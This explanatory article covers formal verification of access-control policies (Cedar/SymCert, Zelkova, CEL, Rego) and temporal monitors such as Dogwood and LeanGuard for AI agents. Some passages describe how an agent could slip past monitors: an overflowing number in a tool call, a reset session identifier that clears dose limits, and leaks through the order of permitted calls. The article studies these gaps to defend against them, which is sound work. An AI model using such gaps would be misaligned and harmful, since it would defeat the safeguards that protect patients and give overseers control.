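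A request and its data are well-formed if every entity mentioned in the request, the data or the policies has an entry in the data, and the hierarchy obeys the two rules. Torlak notes that nearly every interesting property would fail if entries could be missing.

Applications can easily break this condition, because Cedar lets them leave out data that a decision does not need. Suppose the pump's allergy rule reads the patient's allergies from the patient's entity, and the hospital's software fails to supply that entity. Evaluating the rule then causes an error, as a missing past dose did, and the engine may permit a drug to which the patient is allergic. This could happen even if an analysis had proved that the policies never permit such a drug. The theorem would still be true, because it does not cover requests with missing entities. The hospital's software again has to reject those requests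 before the engine evaluates them.

The assumption about the solver covers both cvc5, which Torlak used, and the 566 lines of unproved Lean code that communicate with it. If the solver wrongly reports a counterexample, running the engine on the request it gives exposes the mistake. If it wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, there is no request to run, so this error is more dangerous and harder to notice.

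### How the proof works

The main theorem about the compiler is that replacing the unknowns in a policy's formula with the solver's values gives the same result as evaluating the policy directly. Torlak first tried to prove this in one step in Dafny. The proof reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was brittle, like the team's other Dafny proofs.

The Lean version splits the theorem into two properties. Let *e* be a policy's condition, *U* a request and data with unknowns, and *I* the solver's choice of values for them. Writing *I*(...) for the result of filling in those values, and *E* for the ordinary request and data that *I*(*U*) describes, the proof is a chain of two steps:

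*I*(compile(*e*, *U*)) = compile(*e*, *I*(*U*)) = evaluate(*e*, *E*)

The first step, which Torlak calls interpretability, means that substituting the values before compilation gives the same result as substituting them afterward. The second, reducibility, means that the compiler acts as an ordinary evaluator when its input has no unknowns. (The second equals sign means that the formula and the Cedar value represent the same result.) With these properties, the proof of the main theorem takes four lines. Each property follows from small lemmas about the functions that build formulas, and the proofs for the other components reuse those lemmas.

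In 2024, *Cedar* had already claimed soundness and completeness based on a pen-and-paper proof. According to Torlak, that proof covered only the compiler, and only for a subset of the language, and the team had no method for turning a solver's model into a valid Cedar request. The Lean proofs also caught subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

### Five analyses, and another fault in the dose rule

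Torlak verified five analyses that an AWS service uses:

| Analysis | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Denies all | The policies deny every request |
| Allows all | The policies permit every request |
| Implies | The second set of policies permits every request that the first set permits |
| Equivalent | Two sets of policies permit exactly the same requests |
| Disjoint | Two sets of policies never permit the same request |

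Checking equivalence is useful when somebody reorganizes policies without meaning to change any decision. In one of *Cedar*'s tests, the team took a policy that applied to any action `in` a list of two and replaced it with two policies that each used `==` to name one action. The two versions are equivalent under the original schema, but if somebody later adds an action that belongs to one of the two, the original policy covers it and the replacements do not. A proof about policies therefore holds only for the schema used in the analysis, so the owner has to rerun the analysis when the schema changes.

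Implication lets an owner write a requirement as a policy. The invented hospital could write its dose limit like this, if the schema makes `given` optional and `amount` required:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SetProgram", resource)
when { context has given && context.given + context.amount <= 100 };
```

The analysis then checks whether this policy permits everything that the hospital's real policies permit. With the unsafe repair of the dose rule, it would find a request in which `given` is missing, such as one for 90 mg. The reversed rule, with its `unless` condition, blocks that request, but the analysis would still find a counterexample. Adding a past dose of 64 to a new amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest integer Cedar can represent, causes an overflow error, so the engine ignores the forbid rule and permits the dose. A language model that wrote such a large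 number into a tool call could trigger this, unless the gateway rejected the number first.

The rule needs to check both numbers before adding them:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SetProgram", resource)
unless {
  context has given &&
  context.given >= 0 && context.given <= 100 &&
  context.amount >= 0 && context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.given + context.amount <= 100
};
```

Cedar evaluates these conditions from left to right and stops at the first false one, so it only ever adds small numbers.

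The hospital could easily have missed the overflow if it had phrased its requirement differently. Suppose it had written a policy that permits doses when the total is *above* 100, then checked that this policy and the real ones are disjoint. On the enormous dose, the addition in the new policy would overflow too, so the policy would not permit the dose and the check would pass. Both versions of the requirement look reasonable, but only the first satisfies the third claim behind a guarantee, that the requirement expresses what the hospital means. Cedar's Lean documentation also includes soundness and completeness theorems for an analysis that checks whether a single policy can ever cause an error. Running this analysis on every forbid policy would reveal the overflow however the hospital had phrased its requirement.

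### The version in production

Developers used the Lean version of these analyses to build a prototype, then rewrote SymCert and the analyses in Rust. AWS now runs the Rust version in production for its customers, and daily differential random testing compares it with the Lean version. In the documentation of the open-source Rust library, Cedar's developers promise "trustworthy verification results" because they modeled and verified the compiler in Lean. Assurance here depends on both the proofs and the tests, as it does for the Cedar engine.

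A fault in the analyser is less immediately harmful than one in the engine, because the analyser doesn't decide requests. But if it wrongly approves a policy, the engine may apply that policy for months. The owner of a critical policy could also run the Lean version, since it is public and takes only milliseconds per query.

### The cost in lines and hours

Torlak gives the size of each part in lines of code, and the time in person-hours from detailed logs:

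| Part of SymCert | Model lines | Model hours | Proof lines | Proof hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and formula language | 1,377 | 81 | 16,538 | 327 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 1 | 411 | 11 |
| Hierarchy enforcer and extractor | 280 | 29 | 4,798 | 167 |
| Solver interface (unproved) | 566 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,239 | 158 | 21,747 | 505 |

The total of 663 hours is about 83 eight-hour days. This excludes the Rust version.

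Torlak states that proofs took five times as many hours as models, but the totals in the table give a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The ratio rises to about 4.5 to 1 without the solver interface, which has no proof, and Torlak may have rounded that figure up. The 3.2 figure is better for estimating the hours a similar project would take, because any team would also have to write a solver interface. Neither ratio is comparable with the IAM engine's 5 to 1, which counts lines rather than hours.

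Once the framework existed, modeling all five analyses took only 39 lines and less than an hour, and proving them sound and complete took 512 lines and seven hours. The analyses share most of their code, so one set of proofs covered most of what all five needed.

Every new feature in the Cedar language adds to the cost. Torlak compares the work of adding three features to Cedar's existing Lean model and proofs with the work of adding them to SymCert:

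| New feature | Cedar model and proofs | SymCert |
|---|---|---|
| Entity types with a fixed list of members | 107 lines, 3 days | 22 lines, a few minutes |
| Dates and times | 950 lines, 26 days | 2,537 lines, 8 days |
| Tags, which attach named values to entities | 367 lines, 1 day | 1,261 lines, 4 days |

A developer who was new to Lean did the SymCert work for dates and times, so not everyone on a team needs to be a proof expert. The developers of the language do all this work, and a hospital that changes a policy only has to run the analysis again.

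### Speed and findings on example applications

Torlak tested a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. For each application, the tool checked whether any policy always or never applies, whether one policy implies another, and whether two are equivalent. It made 1,527 queries about 57 policies in roughly 23 seconds on an ordinary quad-core computer. For every application, the median time was below 20 milliseconds to generate a query and below 40 milliseconds to solve one. For four applications, the median solving time rounded to zero, probably because the compiler had often simplified the formula enough that the tool did not need the solver.

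The tool reported two findings in each of three applications. Each finding was either redundancy, where two policies do the same thing, or shadowing, where one policy has no effect because another already covers its requests. Neither gives anyone access they should not have, but both can mislead an administrator. Somebody who deletes one of two overlapping permit policies to revoke a user's access will leave that access in place. Cedar's own developers made these mistakes in small examples meant to teach the language.

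The largest application had only 15 policies, so these times are weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for an organization with thousands. Decidability guarantees only that the algorithm will eventually finish.

### Zelkova, the analyser for IAM policies

AWS had been analysing policies with SMT solvers for years before SymCert. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which answers questions about policies written in the IAM language. Customers and AWS services were already calling Zelkova many millions of times a day when the paper appeared, and Torlak now puts the figure at a billion. SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* lists among Zelkova's uses a feature that stops customers from accidentally making their stored files public.

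Zelkova's basic operation checks whether one policy is at most as permissive as another, as SymCert's implication analysis does. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with a folder of course files. Under the first policy, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read both the exam and the answers. Under the second, anybody can read anything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy permits everything the first does. The reverse check fails because the second policy's author mistakenly blocked only students from the answers, so people outside the course can read them too.

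IAM policies have no entity hierarchy, but they rely heavily on text patterns, in which the wildcard `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into conditions on how a text begins, ends or continues, and more complicated ones into regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. With these wildcards, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable, but every known algorithm can take exponential time on the worst inputs. In practice, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova resolved 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds.

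One of their examples shows how easily such a translation can go wrong. The pattern `ab*bc` matches text that begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", provided the two don't overlap. The text "abc" meets both conditions only by using its "b" twice, so Zelkova's formula has to exclude it explicitly. Without that exclusion, a deny statement with this pattern would appear to block "abc" when the real engine allows it, and Zelkova could report an unsafe policy as safe. The same omission in an allow statement would only cause a false alarm.

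Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms, and people who receive too many may start to ignore them. Backes and colleagues claim their encoding is sound, but no machine-checked proof like SymCert's supports the claim. Torlak believes the same proof method would work for Zelkova.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes building a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for IAM policies. A simple search for wildcards finds many policies that expose data to the public, but Backes and colleagues point out that it misses some violations because it ignores how allow and deny statements interact. In the pump example, a search for suspicious patterns would probably not flag the addition that overflows.

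Zelkova also analyses each policy on its own, while a decision in AWS can depend on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role named Ace in one customer account that requests a photo in another. The photo's policy grants access to Ace's account without naming Ace, and a policy in Ace's account lets Ace read the photo. AWS permits the request because the account delegates its permission to Ace. Zelkova finds no permission for Ace because it analyses only the photo's policy. An analyst who assumed that both policies must grant access separately would wrongly conclude that Ace cannot read the photo.

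Barnett and colleagues built a second tool on top of Zelkova that models how permissions pass between accounts. They used tests rather than a proof to check this model against the real engine and AWS's documentation. The tests exposed unusual cases that led AWS to correct and improve its documentation. SymCert avoids this difficulty because Cedar combines all its policies with one short rule.

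## CEL and Rego: checking policies in more general languages

SymCert can always reach an answer because Cedar's designers left out the features that would make policies too hard to analyse. Many organizations write their rules in less restricted languages, such as Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) and Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Developers can check these policies too, but the results depend on more conditions.

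### CEL and Google's first alternative to proof

A CEL expression is a short formula that a larger application evaluates. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines, uses CEL to reject bad configurations. For example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5` allows at most five copies of a program to run. Google designed CEL to be less than a full programming language so that an expression cannot run forever. An expression can still search a list, as in `groups.exists(g, g == "admin")`, which is true if any entry in `groups` is "admin". An application can also add its own functions to the language.

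In *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024), Google prefers other methods to formal verification. It argues that regulations and policies in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so their translations into logic are ambiguous too, and a proof about a translation may not show compliance. It adds that formal verification often scales poorly to large amounts of data. Google relies on thousands of shared tests to keep the C++, Java and Go versions of CEL consistent.

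As an alternative to proof, Google evaluated policies with some facts missing. A CEL expression can evaluate to true, false, error or unknown. If `x` is unknown, `x && true` is unknown, and CEL reports `x` as the missing value. But `x && false` is false whatever the value of `x`. A definite result like this is a small proof, because it holds for every value of the missing fact. However, the method misses many true results. If the port is unknown, `port > 80 || port <= 80` evaluates to unknown because both comparisons are unknown, although the expression is true for every number.

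The argument about ambiguity is correct, but it concerns intent, the third claim behind a guarantee. A policy can also fail to meet a clear requirement, and a verifier can find such mistakes.

### Three kinds of question for the CEL verifier

Google released a verifier for CEL in August 2026. It translates CEL into formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that AI agents now write and revise policies, and may produce one that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

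A developer can first ask whether two expressions are equivalent. In Google's example, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 in production only:

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

An agent shortens it to:

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the second version means "production and port 80, or else port 443". The solver searches for inputs on which the two versions differ. In production they agree, because both reduce to "port 80 or port 443". Outside production, the first is always false but the second is true for port 443, and the verifier reports this one disagreement. A test suite could easily miss it, since tests of ports 80, 443 and 22 in production and port 80 outside production would all pass. Putting parentheses around the two port conditions repairs the policy.

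The second kind of question is whether an expression is valid, meaning true for all inputs. In Google's example, a rule's author assumed that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80. The verifier disproves this by finding port 81, one of the 944 port numbers for which the rule fails.

For larger policies, developers can state invariants as assumptions and assertions. These use a format that combines several CEL expressions, which pkg.go.dev's *CEL Policy* (2025) describes as a way to reuse parts of a policy. Google's example decides which workloads may run on a cluster. The engine applies the first condition that matches:

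| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The workload is privileged and in production | Permit |
| 2 | The requester is an administrator, or the request has approval | Permit |
| 3 | Anything else | Deny |

The invariant assumes that the request has no approval and that the requester is not an administrator. It asserts that the decision is deny. Let *v* mean that the workload is privileged, *p* that it is in production, *d* that the requester is an administrator, and *a* that the request has approval. The solver looks for values that satisfy the assumptions and break the assertion:

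¬*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ((*v* ∧ *p*) ∨ *d* ∨ *a*)

Since *a* and *d* are false, this reduces to *v* ∧ *p*. The verifier therefore returns a privileged production workload with no approval, from a user who belongs to no groups. Deleting the first condition would make the invariant hold.

The example also shows how hard it is to state a requirement. Google named the invariant "universal_no_unapproved_privileged_prod", but its assumptions do not mention privilege or production, so it forbids every unapproved workload from anyone who is not an administrator, including a harmless one on a test machine. An organization that wanted to allow such harmless workloads would have to add *v* and *p* to the assumptions. Adding too many assumptions is more dangerous, because if no request can satisfy them all, the invariant holds for any policy.

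### What Verified, Violated and Inconclusive mean

The verifier returns Violated when it finds a counterexample. Google promises that every counterexample is real and reproducible, which is a claim of completeness. Developers can check a counterexample by running it through an ordinary CEL engine.

Functions that an application adds to CEL make this promise hard to keep. SUSE's *Introduction to CEL* describes a Kubernetes product in which policies can call functions that verify signatures, use the network and read other resources in the cluster. A solver with no information about a function can treat any return value as possible. Suppose the invented hospital limits a dose to 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a custom function looks up the weight. If the hospital asks whether a dose can ever exceed 200 mg, the solver can give a counterexample in which the patient weighs 5,000 kg.

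The CEL verifier tracks which results depend on functions it cannot model. If a possible violation depends on one, the verifier returns Inconclusive so that a false alarm does not stop an automated release. This is convenient for most software, but real faults can also produce an Inconclusive result. For example, if somebody entered a patient's weight in grams, the function that returns the weight would give 70,000 and the engine would permit an enormous dose. A hospital should therefore treat Inconclusive as a failure until somebody has examined the function, or use a fixed limit that does not depend on it.

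A "verified" result means that the verifier found no counterexample, so its strength depends on how the verifier searched. Google describes the search as bounded model checking with a configurable depth, which keeps the solver from looping forever on formulas about lists and other nested data. Delmas (2026), writing about a tool for Rust programs, explains that a bounded model checker checks properties exhaustively, but only "up to a bound".

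Suppose the hospital's engine must never permit a drug on a patient's allergy list. Searching long lists slows the system down, so somebody adds a condition that skips the check for lists with more than 20 entries. A checker that considers lists of up to ten entries will find no violation, because the smallest violation needs 21 entries. Raising the limit to 25 would expose this mistake, but no finite limit rules out a similar one at a larger size.

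ESBMC, another bounded model checker, can also verify programs without a bound, using *k*-induction. This method requires a proof that the property holds for the first *k* steps, and another that any *k* correct steps lead to a further correct one. In its announcement, Google promises "mathematical certainty" for an infinite range of inputs, but does not explain whether Verified still has that meaning when the search reaches its limit. The verdict can be unconditional for the port example, which contains only a number and a true-or-false value. For policies that search lists, a careful owner would record the limit along with the verdict.

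A Verified result also depends on the translation from CEL to Z3. Google calls its modeling "high-fidelity", but the announcement mentions neither a proof that the translation is correct nor tests that compare it with the CEL engines. SymCert has a proof of the corresponding step for Cedar. Such a proof is useful because, for example, dividing by zero causes an error in CEL but gives an unspecified number in Z3's arithmetic. A translation that ignored this difference would report that `100 / x == 100 / x` is always true, although CEL returns an error when `x` is 0. The translation also has to reproduce the unusual way CEL combines errors. In CEL, `1/0 != 0 && false` is false, while many languages would stop with an error.

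### Why a policy can be easy to run and impossible to analyse

A policy language without endless loops can still be hard to analyse. Running a policy means working out one answer from known facts, while analysing it means considering all possible facts. For example, a computer can instantly check whether three given integers, positive or negative, satisfy *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42. But nobody knew whether any such integers existed until 2019, when two mathematicians found a solution with 17-digit numbers. No algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution.

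CEL's ordinary integers have a fixed size, so this problem does not arise there, but its lists can have any length, which causes a similar one. In 1950 the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not", whether some finite collection of data makes it true. CEL can express any such formula by putting the data into lists and using `all` and `exists`, and Rego can express them too. No analyser for either full language can therefore be sound, complete and certain to finish. It must limit its search, accept only part of the language, or sometimes return no answer. Google's verifier limits the search and sometimes returns Inconclusive. Cedar's designers limited the language so that its conditions cannot loop, even over a list.

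Developers can make CEL policies much easier to verify, and closer to Cedar's in this respect, by switching off list searches and adding no functions of their own. Google recommends switching off the parts of CEL that an application does not need, to keep evaluation fast and predictable.

### Rego and the cost of doing more in the policy

OPA takes a structured document describing a request and evaluates Rego rules against it. Rego's rules can also read other data that the operator has loaded, and call built-in functions, including one that sends a request to a web server. A construct called a comprehension builds a new list from an existing one. The hospital could use it to add up a patient's recent doses:

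```
total := sum([d.mg | some d in input.doses; d.hours_ago < 24])

deny if total + input.amount > 100
```

Cedar cannot do this sum, so the hospital's software had to supply the past dose as `given`. Rego puts the calculation in the policy, where a pharmacist or an auditor can read it. An analyser then has to reason about the sum of a list of any length, while SymCert only had to reason about two numbers. But Cedar leaves the sum to software that SymCert does not analyse, so the sum can still be wrong. A mistake in it becomes a false fact, which falls under the fifth claim.

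The Rego rule has the same weakness as the first Cedar version. If the hospital's software leaves out the list of doses, the comprehension produces an empty list, the total is 0, and the policy allows a 90 mg dose.

Other features make Rego even harder to analyse. If a rule queries a web server, the policy doesn't determine the response, so an analyser must either allow for every possible response or assume something about the server. If a rule reads loaded data, a proof that relies on the current data may no longer hold after an update. When rules join, split and search text of any length, the solver may run forever, which can also happen with CEL's text functions.

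Google acknowledges that Rego is much more powerful than either CEL or Cedar, and recommends it where speed matters little and customers do not share a system. Google also suggests that proofs like Cedar's are possible for Rego because it is based on Datalog. This seems too optimistic, because the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. Rego removes one cause of undecidability by forbidding recursive rules, but it allows negation, which is enough for Trakhtenbrot's theorem to apply. Proofs about particular Rego policies are still possible, especially if the policies use only simple comparisons.

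One way to prove properties of a Rego policy is to rewrite the policy in logic. *Formal Verification for Preventing Misconfigured Access Policies in Kubernetes Clusters* describes a framework that models a cluster's role-based permissions together with its admission policies. Tools such as OPA Gatekeeper enforce admission policies when somebody changes the cluster. An SMT solver then searches the model for a way to violate a stated requirement. Permissions and admission policies need to be modeled together because either can undo a restriction in the other. Any proof applies only to the logical model, so the cluster's owner also needs evidence that OPA makes the same decisions as the model.

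### Choosing a language for AI-written policies

Ease of analysis matters more when a language model writes the policies, because people may read them less closely. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) chose Cedar for such policies in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They say non-specialists can easily read and write Cedar, citing a 2024 security comparison of Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA by Kaoudis and Smith of the security company Trail of Bits.

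In Mondl and colleagues' system, one language model writes Cedar policies from a written document. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions and rules with no effect, and the model tries again if they find any. Other language models judge whether the policies match the document. Mondl and colleagues tested the system on 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records, and replayed past runs of the agent against the resulting policies.

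The policies blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with the benchmark's standard tools tried to change a record. The tasks in these runs were ordinary, not attacks, so a policy that forbade every change would have scored the same. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules enforced, not whether the agent could still do its job. Across all their tests, one of the two rules that blocked most often required confirmation before a change. Cedar's tools can show that such a rule is free of contradictions, but not that the agent's software ever records a confirmation.

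### Agreement between three versions of a policy

If proof is too difficult, developers can write the same policy in several languages and compare the results. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) does this for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Under these principles, an agent needs consent before it processes data for certain purposes, such as marketing. It may use data only for declared purposes, and only the data each purpose needs. Once a person has asked for erasure, the agent must not disclose that person's data.

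All four rules are about traces. Kahani and colleagues wrote each one in Python for the monitor that blocks an agent's actions, in Rego for auditors, and in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. OPA evaluates each request separately, so their software gives it the whole trace as one document. They checked whether the versions marked the same events as violations of the same rules. The Python version agreed with the Rego version on all 720 traces tested, and with the temporal-logic version on all 400 tested.

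This is good evidence against slips in a single version. If the Rego author had left out parentheses, as the agent did in Google's port example, a trace that depended on them would probably have revealed it. If the trials had been independent, 720 agreements would put the rate of disagreement below about 0.4%, by the rule used earlier for the IAM engine. But software generated many of the dialogues by rewording a handful of requests, so the traces cover fewer situations than their number suggests.

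Agreement also says nothing about mistakes that all the versions share. The rule for consent, slightly simplified, is:

∀*i*, *π*: (event *i* processes personal data for purpose *π*, and *π* requires consent) → ∃*j* < *i*: event *j* gives consent for *π*

Suppose a customer agrees to marketing on Monday, withdraws that consent on Tuesday, and receives a marketing email on Wednesday. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so the email is a violation. The formula permits it because the customer consented earlier and the formula has no condition for withdrawal. Every faithful version of the formula, in any language, would also permit the email. Agreement between versions is stronger evidence in Cedar's random tests, because one side of the comparison is a model with proven properties. Neither the Python nor the Rego version had such proofs.

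Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the law. To check that reading, they gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and had it label 251 violations that their own test procedure had identified. Its labels matched theirs on all the erasure cases and 99% of those about unnecessary data, but on only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real uncertainty about when a customer-support message needs consent. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, the same small model that ran the agents, so the mismatches do not show that their reading is wrong, though they do show that the consent rule needs a lawyer's attention more than another implementation.

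The three versions also relied on the same input facts. Before any rule can apply, software has to label each message and tool call with the types of personal data it contains. With perfect labels, the monitor stopped every attack. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of the attacks that had worked without a monitor succeeded again, depending on the application and the type of attack. With half the labels removed, up to 60% did. A Rego or temporal-logic version given the same incomplete labels would have missed the same violations.

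## Dogwood and LeanGuard: rules about sequences of actions

The GDPR consent rule and the hospital's dose limit both depend on what happened earlier in a run. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the hospital's software had to calculate the past dose and include it in the request. An engine for temporal policies keeps the history itself and can apply rules to it.

### Three permitted doses and one overdose

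Suppose the hospital's only rule forbids any single program that would deliver more than 100 mg. The agent proposes 40 mg at 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, each delivered at 10 mg per hour. The engine permits all three, and by midnight the patient has received 120 mg in 16 hours. Lowering the limit would not help, because the agent could make more requests. With a limit of 10 mg, eleven requests would exceed the safe total.

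### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program's actions and stops the program before a forbidden one. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, summarize his answer, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Let *P* be the set of acceptable traces. *P* is a safety property if, for every trace *σ*:

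*σ* ∉ *P* → ∃*n* ∀*τ*: (the first *n* events of *σ*, followed by *τ*) ∉ *P*

This means every unacceptable trace has an opening part that no continuation *τ* can make acceptable. The dose limit is a safety property because once the total passes 100 mg, no later event can undo the overdose. The monitor can block the request that would take the total past the limit.

A rule that something must eventually happen is different, because a monitor can never be certain that it has been broken. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to eventually check the patient after every change to the pump. However long the patient has waited, a nurse could still check later. A 30-minute deadline would make violations detectable, but blocking actions cannot make a nurse check the patient. The hospital can enforce a related safety property by forbidding another change until somebody has checked the patient, but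 the patient may still go unchecked if nobody proposes another change.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, acknowledge that their monitor has this limit. If an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call, so the monitor has nothing to block.

A monitor also cannot enforce a property that compares several runs. Suppose an agent may write to the pharmacy and the laboratory in either order, and an attacker gets it to write to the pharmacy first only if the patient has HIV. Both orders are acceptable, so no single run breaks a rule. Detecting the leak requires comparing this run with the run that would have occurred with another patient. Tiffany and colleagues list the order of permitted calls as one of the channels that Sapien leaves open. Information-flow labels, which restrict what an agent may do after it reads a secret, can close some of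 these channels, but they also block harmless actions.

Schneider's result is an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce if it can only stop actions. To enforce a rule within that limit, the monitor must be able to detect the relevant events and stop them. Monitors that can also insert or change actions can enforce more.

### Dogwood's temporal conditions

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar, in August 2026, and its AgentCore gateway supports it. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The new part is a `when temporal` block, whose conditions refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes the main operators:

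- `formerly within 1h` is true if a matching event occurred in the past hour.
- `since within 1h` is true if a matching event occurred in the past hour and some condition has held ever since.
- `count` and `sum` give the number of matching events in a window, or the total of one of their fields.

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, these operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means the logic can express time limits, and "first-order" means it has variables for data such as amounts and account numbers.

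A tool call can produce three kinds of event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that the engine records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. Following AWS's example of a spending cap, the hospital could write its dose limit like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pump___set_program", resource)
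when temporal {
  exists (dose: Long).
    (sum mg for (mg: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Pump___set_program"::request{
           eventResource: resource,
           input.patient: context.input.patient,
           input.drug: context.input.drug,
           input.amount: mg } && tp(pos)))) == dose
    && dose > 100
};
```

The `patient` and `drug` lines restrict the sum to requests for the same patient and drug. The sum includes earlier requests and the one that the engine is deciding. The variable `pos` is a request's position in the history. Without it, two requests for 40 mg would give the same value of `mg`, and the sum could count them as one.

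Suppose the history starts empty, a permit rule matches every request, and the agent asks for 40 mg four times:

| Time of request | Total for the past 24 hours, including this request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | 40 mg | Permit |
| Monday 14:00 | 80 mg | Permit |
| Monday 20:00 | 120 mg | Deny |
| Tuesday 08:30 | 80 mg | Permit |

By Tuesday at 08:30, the first request is more than 24 hours old. Monday's denied request does not count either, because the engine recorded it as an error event.

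The rule still fails for slow infusions. Suppose that at 08:00 on Monday the agent programs 80 mg at 4 mg per hour, which runs until 04:00 on Tuesday. At 08:01 on Tuesday it requests 80 mg at 10 mg per hour. Monday's request has just left the window, so the engine counts only the new 80 mg and permits it. When the second program ends at 16:01, the patient has received about 128 mg in the previous 24 hours, 48 mg from the first program and 80 mg from the second. The rule counts the full dose at the time of the request, but the hospital's limit applies to the drug as it enters the patient. A 48-hour window would catch this case, but AWS allows no window longer than 24 hours.

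### Simultaneous requests

The choice between request and response events matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes AWS's example of three simultaneous 2,000-dollar transfers under a 5,000-dollar cap. If the rule sums responses, the engine permits all three transfers because none has finished when it checks the others. If the rule sums requests, the engine denies the third because it brings the total to 6,000 dollars. The dose rule sums requests, so it also covers two pumps that the agent programs at the same time.

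One of AWS's own example rules appears to have the weakness that AWS warns about. The rule is meant to make each approval good for one transfer. It permits a transfer only if an approval (in the example, a balance lookup) came within the past hour and no transfer has completed since. Both conditions check for response events. If an agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so one approval covers both. AWS's advice that developers wait for the approval's response before requesting the transfer does not prevent this. Simply replacing the transfer's response event with its request event would not work either, because each transfer would then match itself and the engine would always deny it.

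### What Dogwood's guarantee assumes

The AgentCore gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets every count and sum. AWS warns that a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller". If the language model could choose the identifier, it could get around the dose limit by starting a new session. The hospital's software should set the identifier instead, perhaps using one session per patient so that agents working for different nurses share a history.

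Even then, the history can be lost, because adding or updating any temporal policy on the engine ends its active sessions, and a new session starts empty. Suppose a patient has received 80 mg when a pharmacist edits an unrelated temporal rule. The agent opens a new session, the engine finds no earlier doses, and it permits another 100 mg. The hospital would need to keep both the temporal rule and its Cedar rule, which reads the past dose from the patient's record. The record also includes doses that nurses gave by hand, which never pass through the gateway.

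Dogwood policies with temporal conditions also lose the automated analyses that AWS provides for Cedar. As InfoQ explains, Dogwood evaluates each temporal condition first and puts the result into a Cedar context field. Cedar's proofs therefore cover only what happens after this evaluation, which is the most complicated step, and a mistake in reading the history would give the Cedar engine an incorrect input.

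AWS publishes a reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, but says it is not for authorization in production. An organization that runs its own engine also needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and separation between customers' histories. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine.

### VeriMon and the value of a proved monitor

A program that evaluates temporal rules is easy to get wrong because it has to remember enough of the past to evaluate every rule, discard events as they leave a time window, and match values between events. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove one such program, the monitor VeriMon, correct. They generated executable code from its verified definition.

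They then used differential testing to compare VeriMon with MonPoly and DejaVu, two monitors that specialists had written without such proofs, and found inputs on which the unproved monitors' outputs differed from VeriMon's. A difference between two unproved monitors shows only that at least one is wrong, or that they interpret a formula differently. When one monitor has a proof, the search for the mistake can start with the other. VeriMon's parser and generated code could still contain faults, since the proof does not cover everything needed to run it.

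Dogwood's core uses the same family of logic. A later version of VeriMon also supports sums and other aggregates, so developers could translate Dogwood rules into VeriMon's language and compare the two tools' answers. This would give evidence similar to that from Cedar's random tests, although a mistake in the translation could hide a fault or create a false alarm.

### How LeanGuard defines its operators

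Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) went further in *LEANGUARD*, with a monitor designed for AI agents. They wrote the policies and the engine in Lean and proved that the engine follows a separate definition of the policy language. The definition uses LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic.

LeanGuard has three temporal operators. PREVIOUS is true if a property held at the preceding relevant event. ONCE is true if it held at some event in the history. SINCE is true if some event met one condition and every event after it has met a second condition. Policy authors can add a time window to each operator, or restrict it to events that share a user, conversation or resource.

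Let *e*₁, ..., *e*ₙ be the events so far, with times *t*₁, ..., *t*ₙ, and let *w* be the length of the window. For simple conditions *p* and *q* on single events:

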